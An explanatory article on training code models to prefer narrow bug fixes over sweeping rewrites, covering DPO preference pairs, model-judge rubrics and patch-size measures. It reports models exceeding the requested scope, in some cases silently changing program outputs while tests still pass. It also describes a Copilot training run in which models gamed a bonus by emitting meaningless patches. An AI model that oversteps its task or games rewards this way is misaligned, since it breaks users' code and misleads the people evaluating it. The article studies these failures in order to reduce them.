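# Preference data and model-judge rubrics that favor targeted code patches

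## Narrow fixes, sweeping rewrites and how training compares them

Over-editing is a language model's tendency to change more code than a correct fix requires. The model's patch (the set of lines to add and remove) works, but it also renames variables, adds checks or restructures a function that had little wrong with it. Developers can discourage this by training the model on comparisons that mark the narrow fix as the better answer, or by having a second model grade patches against written criteria that count unrequested changes as a fault.

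*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a short Python function with an off-by-one error. Changing one line fixes it, and the function then passes all five of its tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to validate inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. That version passes the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues also gave the identical input to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median patch ranged from 2 inserted lines to 60, so the bug doesn't require a large patch.

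A test runs the program on some input and compares the result with the expected one, so two programs that return the right values get the same score however many lines were changed. More tests could catch an over-edit that alters behavior, but they can't distinguish programs that behave identically. A benchmark that reports only the share of tasks solved therefore gives a one-line fix and a 60-line patch equal credit if both pass, as does a training procedure that rewards only passing tests. Favoring the narrow fix requires comparing the code itself, usually against a reference patch (some papers call it the gold patch). This is a fix known to be right for the task, either written by a developer or produced by undoing a bug that researchers injected.

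### Pairs, judges and rubrics

A preference pair puts that comparison directly into training by marking one of two answers to the same request as chosen and the other as rejected. For a bug fix, the chosen answer might be the reference patch and the rejected one a working patch that rewrites half the function. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train a small model that trims the patches of other repair systems. In each of their 822 pairs, the developer's patch is the chosen answer and a larger patch is the rejected one.

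When thousands of pairs of answers need comparing, another language model often judges which is better. A model judge scores an answer or picks the better of two. Its verdicts can label preference pairs, serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, or select one of several candidate patches to hand to the user. The last use requires no training. Luo and colleagues used one judge to select developers' patches that were already concise enough to serve as training targets, and it kept 4,109 of 11,821. In an optional mode, another judge decides whether a finished patch is safe to trim.

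A rubric is the list of criteria, often weighted, that a judge applies. The criteria might include whether the patch fixes the reported bug, whether the function still handles empty input, and whether code unrelated to the bug stayed the same. The last is a scope item, a criterion about where and how much a patch changes the code. Without a scope item, a judge has no instruction to penalize GPT-5.4 for its 60 lines, and it might well reward the input validation as a sign of care.

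### Measuring the size of a patch

Researchers use several measures of size, and they can rank the same patches differently. Take a function that should add up a list of numbers:

```python
def total(xs):
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
        s += xs[i]
    return s
```

The loop stops one element early, and the reference patch fixes this by deleting the `- 1`. Suppose a model makes the same fix but also adds two lines at the top of the function, `if xs is None:` and `return 0`. Every test that calls the function with a list gives the same result for both patches.

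| Measure | Reference patch | Larger patch |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added plus lines removed | 2 | 4 |
| Share of lines kept | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Token distance from the buggy code, d | 2/24 = 0.08 | 9/29 = 0.31 |
| Excess edit distance, E | 0 | 0.23 |

The simplest measure is the number of lines a patch adds plus the number it removes, so an altered line counts twice. For each task, Luo and colleagues divide the total for the model's patch by the total for the developer's patch. They then average the ratios over all the tasks the system solved and subtract 100%. The larger patch above would score +100%. This average is sensitive to very small fixes, since a 20-line patch scores +900% if the developer's total was 2.

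The share of lines kept is the code consistency rate from *Less is More* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper's working formula divides the number of surviving original lines by the length of the repaired program, so added lines lower the score even when the model deletes nothing. Dividing by the length of the original program would give both patches in the example 80% and hide the difference.

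Excess edit distance, the measure that Zhu and colleagues use, works on tokens (names, operators, brackets and so on) instead of lines:

E = d(model output, buggy code) − d(reference, buggy code)

Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one function body into the other, divided by the token count of the longer body. Comments and formatting don't count. In the example, the reference patch deletes two tokens from a 24-token body. The larger patch deletes the same two and inserts seven, leaving 29 tokens. E is zero when a repair changes as much as the reference does, and it can be negative when the repair changes less.

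An edit with a high E isn't necessarily needless, because a bug can have more than one reasonable fix. Zhu and colleagues had one annotator inspect 100 passing repairs with high excess distance. Of these, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Still, the measure agrees closely with developers' judgments of which of two patches is easier to review.

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed a different metric, ExcessCode, which is the fraction of changed lines that the test suite never executes. ExcessCode needs no reference patch, but it counts an unnecessary check as covered if the check runs during the tests, so it would miss much of the input validation in a patch like GPT-5.4's.

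### How common large patches are

The controlled evidence comes from short functions. Zhu and colleagues took 400 problems from BigCodeBench, a public collection of Python tasks with solutions and tests, and injected one or two small faults into each correct solution. They drew the faults from a fixed list of changes, such as flipping a comparison, shifting the end of a range or reversing a sort order. They kept a task only if the faulty program failed its tests, and the reference patch undoes the injected faults. The functions average about ten lines. Half of the repairs change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

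Zhu and colleagues ran 50 model settings on these tasks with a plain request to fix the function. Some settings were the same model with and without extended reasoning. E averaged 0.195 over the repairs that passed, which is about 20 to 30 needless tokens, or two to three lines, in a function of average length. The typical excess is therefore far smaller than in the 60-line case. Averages varied widely, from 0.06 for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning to 0.44 for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort.

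Weak coding ability doesn't explain the spread. GPT-5.5 at high effort solved 82% of the tasks with an average E of 0.30, while Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning solved 92% with an average of 0.07. The hardest bugs don't get the biggest rewrites either. Among the six fault types that Zhu and colleagues single out for over-editing, errors in slice bounds (where a piece of a list begins or ends) were repaired most often, at 87%, but had the largest excess, 0.35.

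The excess is also unevenly distributed, which averages don't show. In a larger run, five models each tried to repair 2,000 damaged programs, and 8,195 of the 10,000 repairs passed. About a third of the passing repairs changed no more than the reference patch, and half had an E of 0.1 or less. A quarter exceeded 0.3, and 530 (6.5%) reached 0.5.

Large patches also appear in work on whole repositories, although the evidence there is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues examined 28 repair systems from the November 2025 public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from GitHub projects. They counted only patches that resolved the issue. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, counting both additions and removals. Compared with developers' patches, the median system's patches changed 121.78% more lines, touched 13% more files and raised cyclomatic complexity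 (the number of independent paths through the code) by 44% more.

Edits to tests and to scripts that reproduce the bug inflate some of these figures. Four systems exceed +1,000%, the highest at +15,143%, and in each, 79% to 100% of the successful patches contain such edits. These edits affect the median less, since the median system has only seven such patches, but they can still raise it. Five systems have none, and their averages run from +18% to +98%, all below the overall median. Cortexa, however, has only one such patch among 341 and still averages +118%.

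*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) sorts the extra lines by kind. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the lines that agents add beyond the developers' are tests and 13% are documentation, and 11 of 18 models leave less unneeded code in their patches than the developers do. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, most of the extra edits (58%) are code. Luo and colleagues' median is therefore good evidence that agents' patches are big, but weaker evidence that agents rewrite working code more than people do. Developers' patches are also a loose standard of minimality, since Luo and colleagues' judge accepted only about a third of its candidates as concise.

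An obvious remedy is to ask the model for smaller edits. When Zhu and colleagues added a clause telling the model to keep as much of the original code as possible, average E fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the share of solved tasks rose by 2.3 percentage points. But Luo and colleagues found that repair systems with an explicit instruction to keep patches small averaged +209%, against +191% for systems without one. The first result is a better test of the instruction, because it compares the same model on the same tasks with and without the clause. The second compares systems that also differ in many other ways. For example, those that revise a patch repeatedly average +406%, against +96% for those that don't. Still, the clause removed only about a third of the excess. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found a similar remainder when it measured edit precision, roughly the share of a model's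 edits that were needed to fix the bugs. No leading model it tested exceeded 72%, even with an explicit instruction to debug minimally, so training and selection have to deal with the rest.

### What the extra code consists of

To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the 530 passing repairs whose E was at least 0.5. All 530 come from the larger run of 2,000 damaged programs, which includes the original 400 tasks, and 104 are repairs of those tasks. One repair can carry several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

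| Kind of over-editing | Share of all 530 | Share without GPT-5.5's own repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | 53.0% | A faulty check on numeric data needs a small correction; the model adds JSON parsing and handling for several other input types |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | 69.7% | The model replaces a simple count of fruit with its own dictionaries and loops |
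| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | 29.7% | A log of separate records becomes one JSON array |
| Added features | 23.6% | 30.0% | A plot gains a legend, a grid, and lines for the mean and standard deviation |
| Backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% | 0.9% | The model adds a built-in list of stopwords in case the normal one fails to load |

GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs that it labelled, and these partly explain the near tie at the top of the table. Without them, rewritten data flow leads by a clear margin. The figures imply that about four in five of GPT-5.5's own large repairs contain defensive checks. The labels look fairly sound. Among passing repairs no larger than the reference patch, 98.3% received no label. When five models independently labelled a sample of 500 repairs, they agreed well on every category except changed outputs, where agreement was moderate.

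The mix also shifts with the size of the excess. When Zhu and colleagues extended the labelling to all 8,195 passing repairs, defensive checks appeared in 34% of the moderately oversized ones (E between 0.1 and 0.3), while rewritten data flow appeared in only 11%. Changed outputs or side effects, the most troubling category for anyone relying on tests, already appeared in 29% of that group. In the logging example, the program had recorded processor measurements one record per line, and GPT-5.5's repair gathered them into a single array. The tests still passed, but another program that read the log line by line would no longer work.

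## Comparison pairs built from a known small fix

A comparison pair can teach a model about changes that tests miss, but only if someone knows which of the two patches is about as small as the bug allows. One way to know is to start with the small fix and then make a larger patch to pair with it. Researchers have done this by breaking working code, by having a model pad a developer's patch, and by mixing a fix with unrelated commits.

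### Breaking working code

Zhu and colleagues created their repair tasks by injecting bugs into correct programs, so undoing the injected changes is a known fix. Their script parses each program into a syntax tree and applies faults from 14 families, such as removing a call to `.copy()`, starting a running total at 1 instead of 0, or swapping a mean for a median. Faulty edge-case guards, arithmetic operators and comparisons make up just over half of the 568 faults in their evaluation tasks.

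The researchers created the bugs with a script rather than a language model because a script controls how local each bug is, and because an oversized repair is easier to interpret when the intended change is known. They made 4,141 more damaged programs for training in the same way, with one to ten bugs in each.

The reversal isn't always the smallest fix. A program with two faults fails its tests even if only one of them matters. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a program that counts words, the reference patch corrects an increment and also removes a sort argument that had no effect. Some of the 20 extra fault types they reserved for testing can have little or no effect. For instance, replacing `list.append(x)` with `list.extend([x])` leaves the behavior unchanged. This may be why 8.5% of their trained models' correct repairs on the reserved fault types changed fewer tokens than the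 reference. A program with a single fault avoids the problem because that fault alone makes the tests fail.

Reversing an injected bug gives a developer only the small fix in a pair. To get the large one, the developer can give the damaged program to a model and keep any repair that passes the tests but changes more than the reversal does. Five models run on 2,000 damaged programs produced 5,551 such repairs without being asked for extra code. Zhu and colleagues built their preference pairs differently, by sampling several repairs from the model being trained and using the reversal only to rank them.

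The main doubt about injected bugs is how closely they resemble real ones. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes a system for generating repair tasks, notes that small mutations tend to cause failures close to the damaged line. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that bugs an agent plants on request are less varied than real ones and typically far simpler. It instead has an agent add a feature and keeps the result if an existing test breaks. This method produced the hardest bugs for all three models in the comparison. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes other sources of bugs, including deleted blocks of code, reverted past changes and an agent's own failed repairs.

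Training on bugs from botched features or deleted blocks may produce better debuggers, but these bugs are less useful for building comparison pairs about patch scope. Undoing a botched feature removes the feature along with the bug. Restoring a deleted block fixes the program, but a shorter block might have worked too. A one-token fault in a ten-line function is more artificial, but because only one token changed, it is hard to find a smaller fix than reversing it.

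### Enlarging a developer's patch

To train RECAP, their patch trimmer, Luo and colleagues took about 19,000 tasks from the training portion of SWE-bench, each with an issue and the developer's patch. They removed empty, malformed and very long cases, then kept the 4,109 whose patches GPT-5.2 judged to be minimal and to contain none of a list of needless changes. They sampled half of these (2,054), preserving the mix of repositories and patch sizes. They assigned 1,643 to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate a target answer, and 411 to preference pairs.

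GPT-5.2 also wrote the larger patches. Luo and colleagues gave it a developer's patch and told it to write a larger one that preserved the fix, using seven categories of needless change as a guide.

| Category | Typical changes |
|---|---|
| Overly complex solutions | Elaborate logic where a simple condition would do; a new framework for a small fix |
| Unnecessary or irrelevant changes | Edits to unrelated code or extra files; needless helper functions |
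| Code overwrite | Rewriting a whole function; repeating work that earlier code already does |
| Overfitting fixes | Separate checks for individual cases; catching an error in the caller instead of removing its cause |
| Documentation and comments | Docstrings or comments that explain the fix |
| Reinventing or bypassing abstractions | Writing by hand what an existing helper or built-in option provides |
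| Formatting noise | Blank lines, renaming, reordered imports |

In a second method, GPT-5.2 works without a starting patch. It receives the issue, the relevant code and a request for an extensive patch, and it writes ten versions. Luo and colleagues keep the largest. They call this rejection sampling, which usually means keeping the best of several attempts, but here they select only by size.

One might expect the bloated patch to become the rejected answer in a pair. In RECAP it is the input. The `total` function from the previous section can illustrate the steps with invented code. The developer's patch deletes the `- 1` that made the loop stop early. An inflated version might leave the file like this:

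```python
def _prepare(xs):
    """Return a list that is safe to add up."""
    if xs is None:
        return []
    return list(xs)

def total(xs):
    # Include the last element in the sum
    values = _prepare(xs)
    s = 0
    for i in range(len(values)):
        s += values[i]
    return s
```

The patch now adds ten lines and removes two. It contains a needless helper, a check for a case nobody reported, and comments about the fix. Luo and colleagues give the model they are training a patch like this, along with the issue and the surrounding code. The model has already learned some trimming from the supervised examples. They sample ten trimmed versions from it. Suppose one drops the helper and the comments but still begins with `if xs is None:` and `return 0`.

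| Part of the training example | What the patch does | Lines added plus lines removed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Fixes the loop; adds a helper, a check and comments | 12 |
| Rejected answer | Fixes the loop; adds a check | 4 |
| Chosen answer | Fixes the loop | 2 |

In each pair, the developer's patch is the chosen answer and a larger sampled patch is the rejected one. Each of the 411 developer patches is used twice, once with an inflated input and once with the largest of ten patches written from scratch, which gives 822 pairs. Since no input dropped out, at least one of the ten trimmed versions must have been larger than the developer's patch every time. Luo and colleagues don't say how they chose the rejected answer when several were larger.

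These pairs train a model to finish trimming a bloated patch, not to write a small patch from a bug report. To train the second skill, a developer could use the same material but give the model only the bug report and the code, with the bloated patch as the rejected answer.

If every training input were bloated, the model might learn to cut whatever it receives. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues include "as-is" examples, in which a concise developer patch is both the input and the target. They used 328 of the 1,643 developer patches in the supervised set this way, or 20%. Each of the other 1,315 patches yields two bloated inputs, so as-is examples make up only 11% of the 2,958 supervised examples from SWE-bench. They are 7% of the whole supervised set, which also includes tangled commits and 1,227 pairs of correct solutions from Dai and colleagues' earlier work. The preference pairs include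 no as-is examples. After supervised training alone, the model still broke many working patches, so the as-is examples weren't a sufficient safeguard.

### Separating a fix from a tangled commit

Developers often commit a bug fix together with unrelated work, such as a change to the build settings. Researchers call this a tangled commit. If the fix also exists separately, the tangled commit can serve as the large patch and the fix as the small one, so there is no need to have a model generate the unrelated changes. Luo and colleagues used 533 such cases, all as supervised examples, with the tangled commit as the input, the fix alone as the target, and the fix's commit message in place of an issue report.

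*Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits* (Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin, 2026) uses artificial tangled commits. Each joins, end to end, the changes from up to five single-purpose commits in the same repository. People had labelled these commits by type, such as fix, documentation or build, and each commit in a tangle has a different type. One tangled commit combines an updated compiler version in a project's automated test settings with a one-line fix that makes a parser skip empty lines. The two changes are in different files, and the message for the fix mentions skipping empty lines, so a model could find the right part by matching words, with little understanding of the code.

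That example is fairly typical. Koh and colleagues found that few of their tangles contain two concerns that touch the same file. They acknowledge that real tangles are tighter, with concerns sharing variables or even statements. Their tangles also mix more kinds of work than real ones do. They balanced the dataset so every type appears equally often, which implies that 450 of the 700 tangled commits containing a fix combine four or five types. Earlier studies they cite found that over 90% of real tangled commits involve three or fewer.

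The lack of overlap matters because much of the unneeded code that agents write lies close to the fix. For *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, researchers at Microsoft reverted each block of an agent's patch one at a time and reran the tests to see whether it was needed. Of the 3,753 blocks flagged as unneeded, only 43% lay outside functions that the developer had also edited. To remove the rest, a model has to separate needed from unneeded lines within a single function, and joined-up commits give it little practice at that.

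Real bug-fixing commits would offer more, but they include many changed lines that don't contribute to the fix. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimated that only 22% to 38% of changed lines do. Much of the rest is tests and documentation, and within production code, 60% to 93% of changed lines contribute to the fix. Pairs that compare whole commits with the fixing lines alone would therefore largely teach a model to delete tests and documentation.

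### How inflated patches differ from unprompted ones

RECAP's instructions for inflation cover much of what models add unprompted. Among the kinds of over-editing that Zhu and colleagues labelled, defensive checks resemble RECAP's "overfitting fixes", and rewritten data flow resembles its "code overwrite" and "overly complex solutions". But changed outputs or side effects match none of RECAP's seven categories, and added features fit only loosely under unrelated changes.

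The missing category matters because surplus code in agents' patches usually changes what the program does. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* used a model to write short scripts that compared the program with and without each block the tests didn't need. Of 3,559 such blocks, 89% changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an exception on inputs near those in the tests. For 36% of the blocks, the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch, so the block did something useful that the tests had failed to cover. For 45%, the developer's patch behaved like the version without the block, so the block was an unrequested change in behavior. RECAP's categories mostly describe longer ways to do the same thing, so they probably produce too many harmless blocks like the remaining 11%, which had no visible effect.

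The seven categories also leave out tests, which account for most of what agents add on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench stores developers' tests separately from their patches, so the chosen answers contain almost none. A trimmer trained on these answers therefore gets little training signal to keep a test, even a good one. In the Microsoft study, the tests that agents added caught 68% of small bugs planted in the patched code, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files.

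A model might also learn the inflator's style instead of scope. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to produce every bloated SWE-bench input, so the easiest sign of excess to learn might be one of its habits, such as adding a comment that explains the fix. GPT-5.2 also decided which developer patches were concise, so any kind of excess it doesn't detect could remain in the chosen answers. But the finished trimmer also shrank real patches from four repair systems, three of which ran on Claude models, so it can't have learned only to undo GPT-5.2's habits.

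Those results don't separate the effect of patch scope from that of authorship, because developers wrote every chosen answer and the model in training wrote every rejected one. DPO could widen the gap between chosen and rejected answers by favoring the way developers name variables or arrange code, without changing the model's preference between narrow and broad patches. A more direct check would test whether the trained model prefers a narrow patch to a broad one when the same author wrote both.

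### Rejected answers that nobody tested

Luo and colleagues select rejected answers by size and don't report testing them. This does no harm in the `total` example, because the rejected patch works and differs from the chosen one only in the extra check. But if the model had kept the helper and put the `- 1` back, its patch would be broken and still larger than the developer's, so it would still qualify as the rejected answer. A model trained on that pair could learn to prefer working code over broken code while continuing to add unnecessary checks.

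We don't know how many of the 822 pairs are like this, but there is a hint that some are. Luo and colleagues found that training on the pairs restored much of the correctness lost in supervised training. They attribute this to the rejected answers being over-aggressive simplifications, which is hard to reconcile with their rule of admitting only patches larger than the developer's. A patch can fit both descriptions if it keeps some of the padding but drops a line that the fix needs, and pairs with such patches would teach correctness. Alternatively, the rejected answers may have mattered less, and the model may have improved because DPO made it more likely to reproduce developers' patches.

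The size rule also often excludes the most obvious examples of cutting too much, because a patch trimmed until the fix is gone will often be smaller than the developer's patch. A set of pairs meant to teach restraint could include these failures as rejected answers. It could also include the as-is examples as preference pairs, with a concise patch as both the input and the chosen answer, and a shorter, broken patch as the rejected answer.

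Running the tests on all ten samples would let the developer separate pairs about scope from pairs about correctness and decide how many of each kind to use. A larger patch that passes gives a pair about scope, and any patch that fails gives a pair about correctness. The separation would be imperfect because tests miss a good deal. On SWE-bench Verified, the Microsoft researchers could revert a third of the code blocks in developers' own patches without failing a test, although most of those blocks did affect behavior. Testing would still remove the most obvious failures, and Zhu and colleagues use it when building their own pairs, discarding every candidate repair that fails before they compare sizes.

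## Comparison pairs drawn from several working repairs

The two answers in each RECAP pair differ in authorship as well as size. Sampling several repairs of the same bug from a single model largely removes the difference in authorship. Researchers can then pair a small repair that passes the tests with a larger one that also passes.

### Ranking eight attempts at one bug

Zhu and colleagues use Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the small open model they are training, to sample eight repairs of each damaged training program. They rank the passing repairs by token distance to the reference repair, then use the closest as the chosen answer and the farthest as the rejected one. Their 4,141 damaged programs yield at most one pair each, and fewer than 4,141 in total if any program has fewer than two passing repairs. They don't state a minimum difference between the two answers.

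The method ranks repairs by their distance to the reference, which isn't quite the same as the size of the edit. An exact reversal ranks above a repair that fixes the bug in a different but equally small way.

The `total` function from the first section illustrates the ranking. Its loop stops one element early because it runs to `len(xs) - 1`. Suppose a model writes the eight invented repairs below. The last column gives the number of tokens by which each function body differs from the reference repair.

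| Repair | Passes the tests | Tokens from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the `- 1` | Yes | 0 |
| Deletes the `- 1` and writes `range(0, len(xs))` | Yes | 2 |
| Leaves the code unchanged | No | 2 |
| Changes `- 1` to `+ 1` | No | 2 |
| Deletes the `- 1` and returns 0 if `xs` is `None` | Yes | 7 |
| Loops over the items directly, with `for x in xs` | Yes | 11 |
| Adds the `None` check and skips items that aren't numbers | Yes | 22 |
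| Adds both of those and wraps a single value in a list | Yes | 40 |

The unchanged code is only two tokens from the reference. Without the tests, it would rank ahead of four working repairs.

Zhu and colleagues' rule would pair the exact fix with the 40-token repair. A researcher who wanted more data could instead use all 15 pairs of the six passing repairs, marking the smaller repair in each as chosen. Some of those labels would be doubtful. For example, the direct loop is simpler than the original and many Python programmers would prefer it, but it would lose by four tokens to the repair with a needless `None` check. Requiring a minimum size difference between the two repairs removes such pairs.

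| Minimum gap in tokens | Pairs left | Pairs that reject the direct loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 6 | 0 |
| 30 | 3 | 0 |

With a gap of 20, every remaining pair rejects a repair that silently skips items, so the labels are easy to defend. But the typical excess in Zhu and colleagues' evaluation was only about 20 to 30 tokens, so a gap of 30 would discard many ordinary over-edits and leave mostly drastic ones. A model trained on those could learn to avoid 60-line rewrites without learning to leave out a needless check.

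A minimum gap also changes which bugs the data cover. If all the passing repairs of a bug lie within three tokens of the reference, even a gap of 10 removes that bug from the training set. The remaining bugs are those that lead to rewrites, such as errors in slice bounds.

The comparison also depends on the unit. Dividing each count by the length of the longer function body, as excess edit distance does, would tie the direct loop with the repair that skips items at 0.5, because the direct loop shortens the function and its 11 tokens are therefore a larger share of the total.

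Whatever the size of the gap, the chosen answer can only be as good as the model's best sample. If all eight samples included the `None` check, the chosen answer would include it too, and the pair would not train the model to drop it.

### A programmer's next correct submission

People also write several versions of the same program. CodeNet, a public archive of submitted solutions to programming problems, contains many natural repairs because people who fail a problem often submit a corrected version later. Dai and colleagues used data from this archive to train AdaPatcher, a system in which one model marks the lines that look wrong and another repairs them.

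For each person and problem, Dai and colleagues compare incorrect programs with the same person's later correct ones. They strip the comments and compute BLEU, a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. They discard pairs that score 0.6 or less and keep the most similar of the rest. They then add a randomly selected test that the incorrect program fails, to form a triplet of buggy code, failed test and correct code.

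The most similar correct submission is a reasonable stand-in for a small fix, but it isn't known to be the smallest possible one. The programmer may have tidied up other code while debugging, and two programs can have a similarity score above 0.6 despite many differences.

The size of the dataset is slightly uncertain. Dai and colleagues report 52,168 triplets, but their training, validation and test sets (50,023, 927 and 1,668) add up to 52,618, so two digits were probably swapped. The 1,227 pairs of correct solutions that Luo and colleagues took from this work must be a different selection, because each triplet contains only one correct program.

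Dai and colleagues calculate the code consistency rate, the share of lines kept, as follows:

Consistency = (k − a) / (k + b − a)

Here a is the number of lines the repair deletes or alters, and b is the number it adds or alters. The paper defines k as the length of the fixed program, but the formula gives the share of lines kept only if k is the length of the buggy program. For a program of 28 lines, the average in the training set, altering one line gives 27/28, or 96%. Altering that line and adding ten more gives 27/38, or 71%.

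Open-source models in the experiments often returned the buggy code unchanged, which would score 100%, so Dai and colleagues set the score to zero in those cases. They count a program as changed only if Git, the version-control tool, reports deleted or modified lines. Taken literally, this rule would also give zero to a repair that only inserts lines, such as one that adds a missing guard.

Dai and colleagues form the preference pairs in a later step, by running their trained repair model and testing its output. In one passage they describe a pair as two programs that differ in how much they modify the original. In their formal definition, however, the chosen answer is a correct program with fewer modifications and the rejected answer is an incorrect program with more. They don't report the number of pairs or a required gap in consistency rate.

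If the rejected answers do fail the tests, the pairs may teach correctness instead of scope, as RECAP's untested rejected answers may.

### Developers' corrections of AI-written code

In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected evidence of what working developers would change in a model's code, which sampled repairs and contest submissions do not show. They used an extension to the code editor VS Code that offered suggestions from 20 models and saved the file whenever a developer paused for a second. The dataset, DECODE, contains 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers.

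Treating the developer's version as the chosen answer and the model's as the rejected one is unreliable because many of the edits aren't corrections. In 56% of the snapshots, the developer changed what the code does, for instance by adding a method, and some of these changes may be the next step in writing the program. The developer improved code quality in another 14%, adjusted names or values to fit the surrounding file in 10%, and removed the suggestion in 9%. The files also come without tests, so researchers can't easily check that the later version works.

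Developers also tend to keep a suggestion nearly whole or delete it. They abandoned 31% of suggestions within 15 minutes, and in 36% of cases they had written less than 5% of the final code themselves. Small, deliberate corrections would make the best pairs, but they are probably a modest part of the 53,614.

Liang and colleagues used the data for supervised fine-tuning instead of preference training. They trained six small open models to predict the final version of a suggestion from the original and the developer's first edit. To test for over-editing, they wrote 15 short Python problems and marked the lines that should stay the same. The prompt told both the fine-tuned models and large frontier models to make only the minimal necessary edits. On average, the frontier models changed 3.5 lines unnecessarily, and the fine-tuned models changed 1.5. In one problem, the developer is starting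 to add a comment, and DeepSeek-V3.2 deletes the comment mark and rewrites the loop.

These figures don't show that fine-tuning reduced over-editing, because the two groups contain different models. A fair test would count the same small models' unnecessary edits before and after training, but Liang and colleagues don't report the count from before training. The small models were also worse at the task. The best scored 0.53 out of 1 for correctness, compared with 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

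Liang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to trust the developer's first edit too much and leave that code alone, even when it was unfinished. Making no further changes accounted for 26% of errors.

### When the larger repair is also reasonable

Ranking by size assumes that the larger of two working repairs is worse. The audit of large repairs from the first section gives some idea of how often this is wrong. Of the repairs that the annotator could decide on, 82.3% contained unnecessary edits and the rest were valid alternatives. Zhu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 73.5% to 88.6% for the 82.3%, so valid alternatives could plausibly make up 11% to 26% of such repairs.

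Roughly one in six rejected answers might be a legitimate fix. The true rate in a training set could be higher or lower, because the audit covered only repairs with a high excess and relied on one person's judgment. Legitimate fixes may well be more common among rejected answers that are only slightly larger than the chosen ones.

A pair that rejects a working repair in favor of a smaller one does harm when the larger repair is better, for example because it removes the cause of a bug while the smaller one hides a symptom. In other cases the pair can be harmless, since the chosen repair is smaller and a reviewer may prefer it.

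Chosen answers can contain unnecessary edits too. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 1,432 passing repairs whose excess edit distance was above zero but no more than 0.1. It found at least one kind of over-editing in 35% of them, and found that 18% changed outputs or side effects. So if none of the eight samples matches the reference, the closest one may still change what the program does.

Changing the measure can also reverse a pair's label. Zhu and colleagues describe two cases in which OpenAI's o4-mini fixed the bugs and renamed nearby variables, while GPT-4.1 rewrote entire statements. The o4-mini patches are smaller by token distance, but CodeBLEU, a version of BLEU adapted to code, gives GPT-4.1's patches better scores because renaming a variable disrupts many short sequences, while rewriting a statement leaves the surrounding text intact. Dai and colleagues used BLEU to select submissions,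 so they could have favored some rewrites over repairs that renamed a variable.

One safeguard is to keep only pairs that two different measures rank the same way. This probably wouldn't discard many pairs if the measures are well chosen. Zhu and colleagues found that, across 1,123 correct repairs, excess edit distance had a rank correlation of about 0.91 with both a line-based measure and one that compares syntax trees.

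### Pairs in which the wider change should win

If the preferred patch in every pair is the smaller one, the data contain no examples where a larger change is better. A model can fit such data by always editing less, even when a bug needs a wider fix. In the extreme case, it would return the code unchanged, as the open-source models in Dai and colleagues' experiments often did without any such training.

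One of Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggests that this is a real risk. They repeated their training with exactly one fault in each program. DPO on the resulting pairs cut average excess edit distance from 0.089 to 0.013, but the share of test programs that the model repaired fell from 74.5% to 64.0%. Both answers in every pair had passed the tests, so the model couldn't learn from the pairs that a broken repair is worse than a large one. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for failed repairs reduced edit size without this loss, repairing 75.3% of the same test programs with an excess of 0.024.

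Weak tests can also make the wrong patch win when passing patches are ranked by size alone. Suppose two functions lack the same check, but the tests exercise only one of them. A patch that repairs only that one passes and is smaller, so it beats a patch that repairs both. Something similar could happen often with agents' patches, since the Microsoft study found that many of the code blocks that the tests don't need are useful.

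*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams, describes how they trained a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. A model judge scored each edit on 14 criteria, including whether it was necessary, instead of ranking edits by size. The teams used this judge to filter training data and to set the reward in reinforcement learning. Separate rules limited the length of a patch.

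At one stage the team added a bonus for responses that contained several patches. The models learned to earn it with meaningless patches, such as trivial comments. In an offline test, a model judge estimated how often users would accept the suggestions. The median estimate was 30.7% for nine versions trained with the bonus and 34.4% for nine trained without it. The versions also differed in other ways, so the bonus may not account for the whole difference.

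Later, the team suspected that suggestions were too short. When they tried the model as a replacement for Copilot's separate code-completion model, the number of characters that users accepted and kept for 30 seconds fell by 19%. In response, they had a language model rewrite 908 short or incomplete suggestions into longer, complete ones, and counted each one ten times in the training data. They also added a judge that rejects incomplete code, such as a function signature without a body. The average patch grew from 38 to 59 inserted characters, but this didn't reliably lead users to keep more code, since five later versions still showed significant losses on a similar measure.

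The completeness judge would be useful for building preference pairs because it can accept a suggestion shorter than the reference if nothing is missing. It therefore penalizes an edit for doing too little without rewarding extra length. However, completing a line of code is a different task from fixing a bug, and the 908 rewritten suggestions aren't preference pairs.

Zhu, Luo and Dai and their colleagues all describe selection rules that make the narrower patch the chosen one, so none of their sets of pairs includes a case where the wider change should win. It's unclear whether other published sets include such cases.

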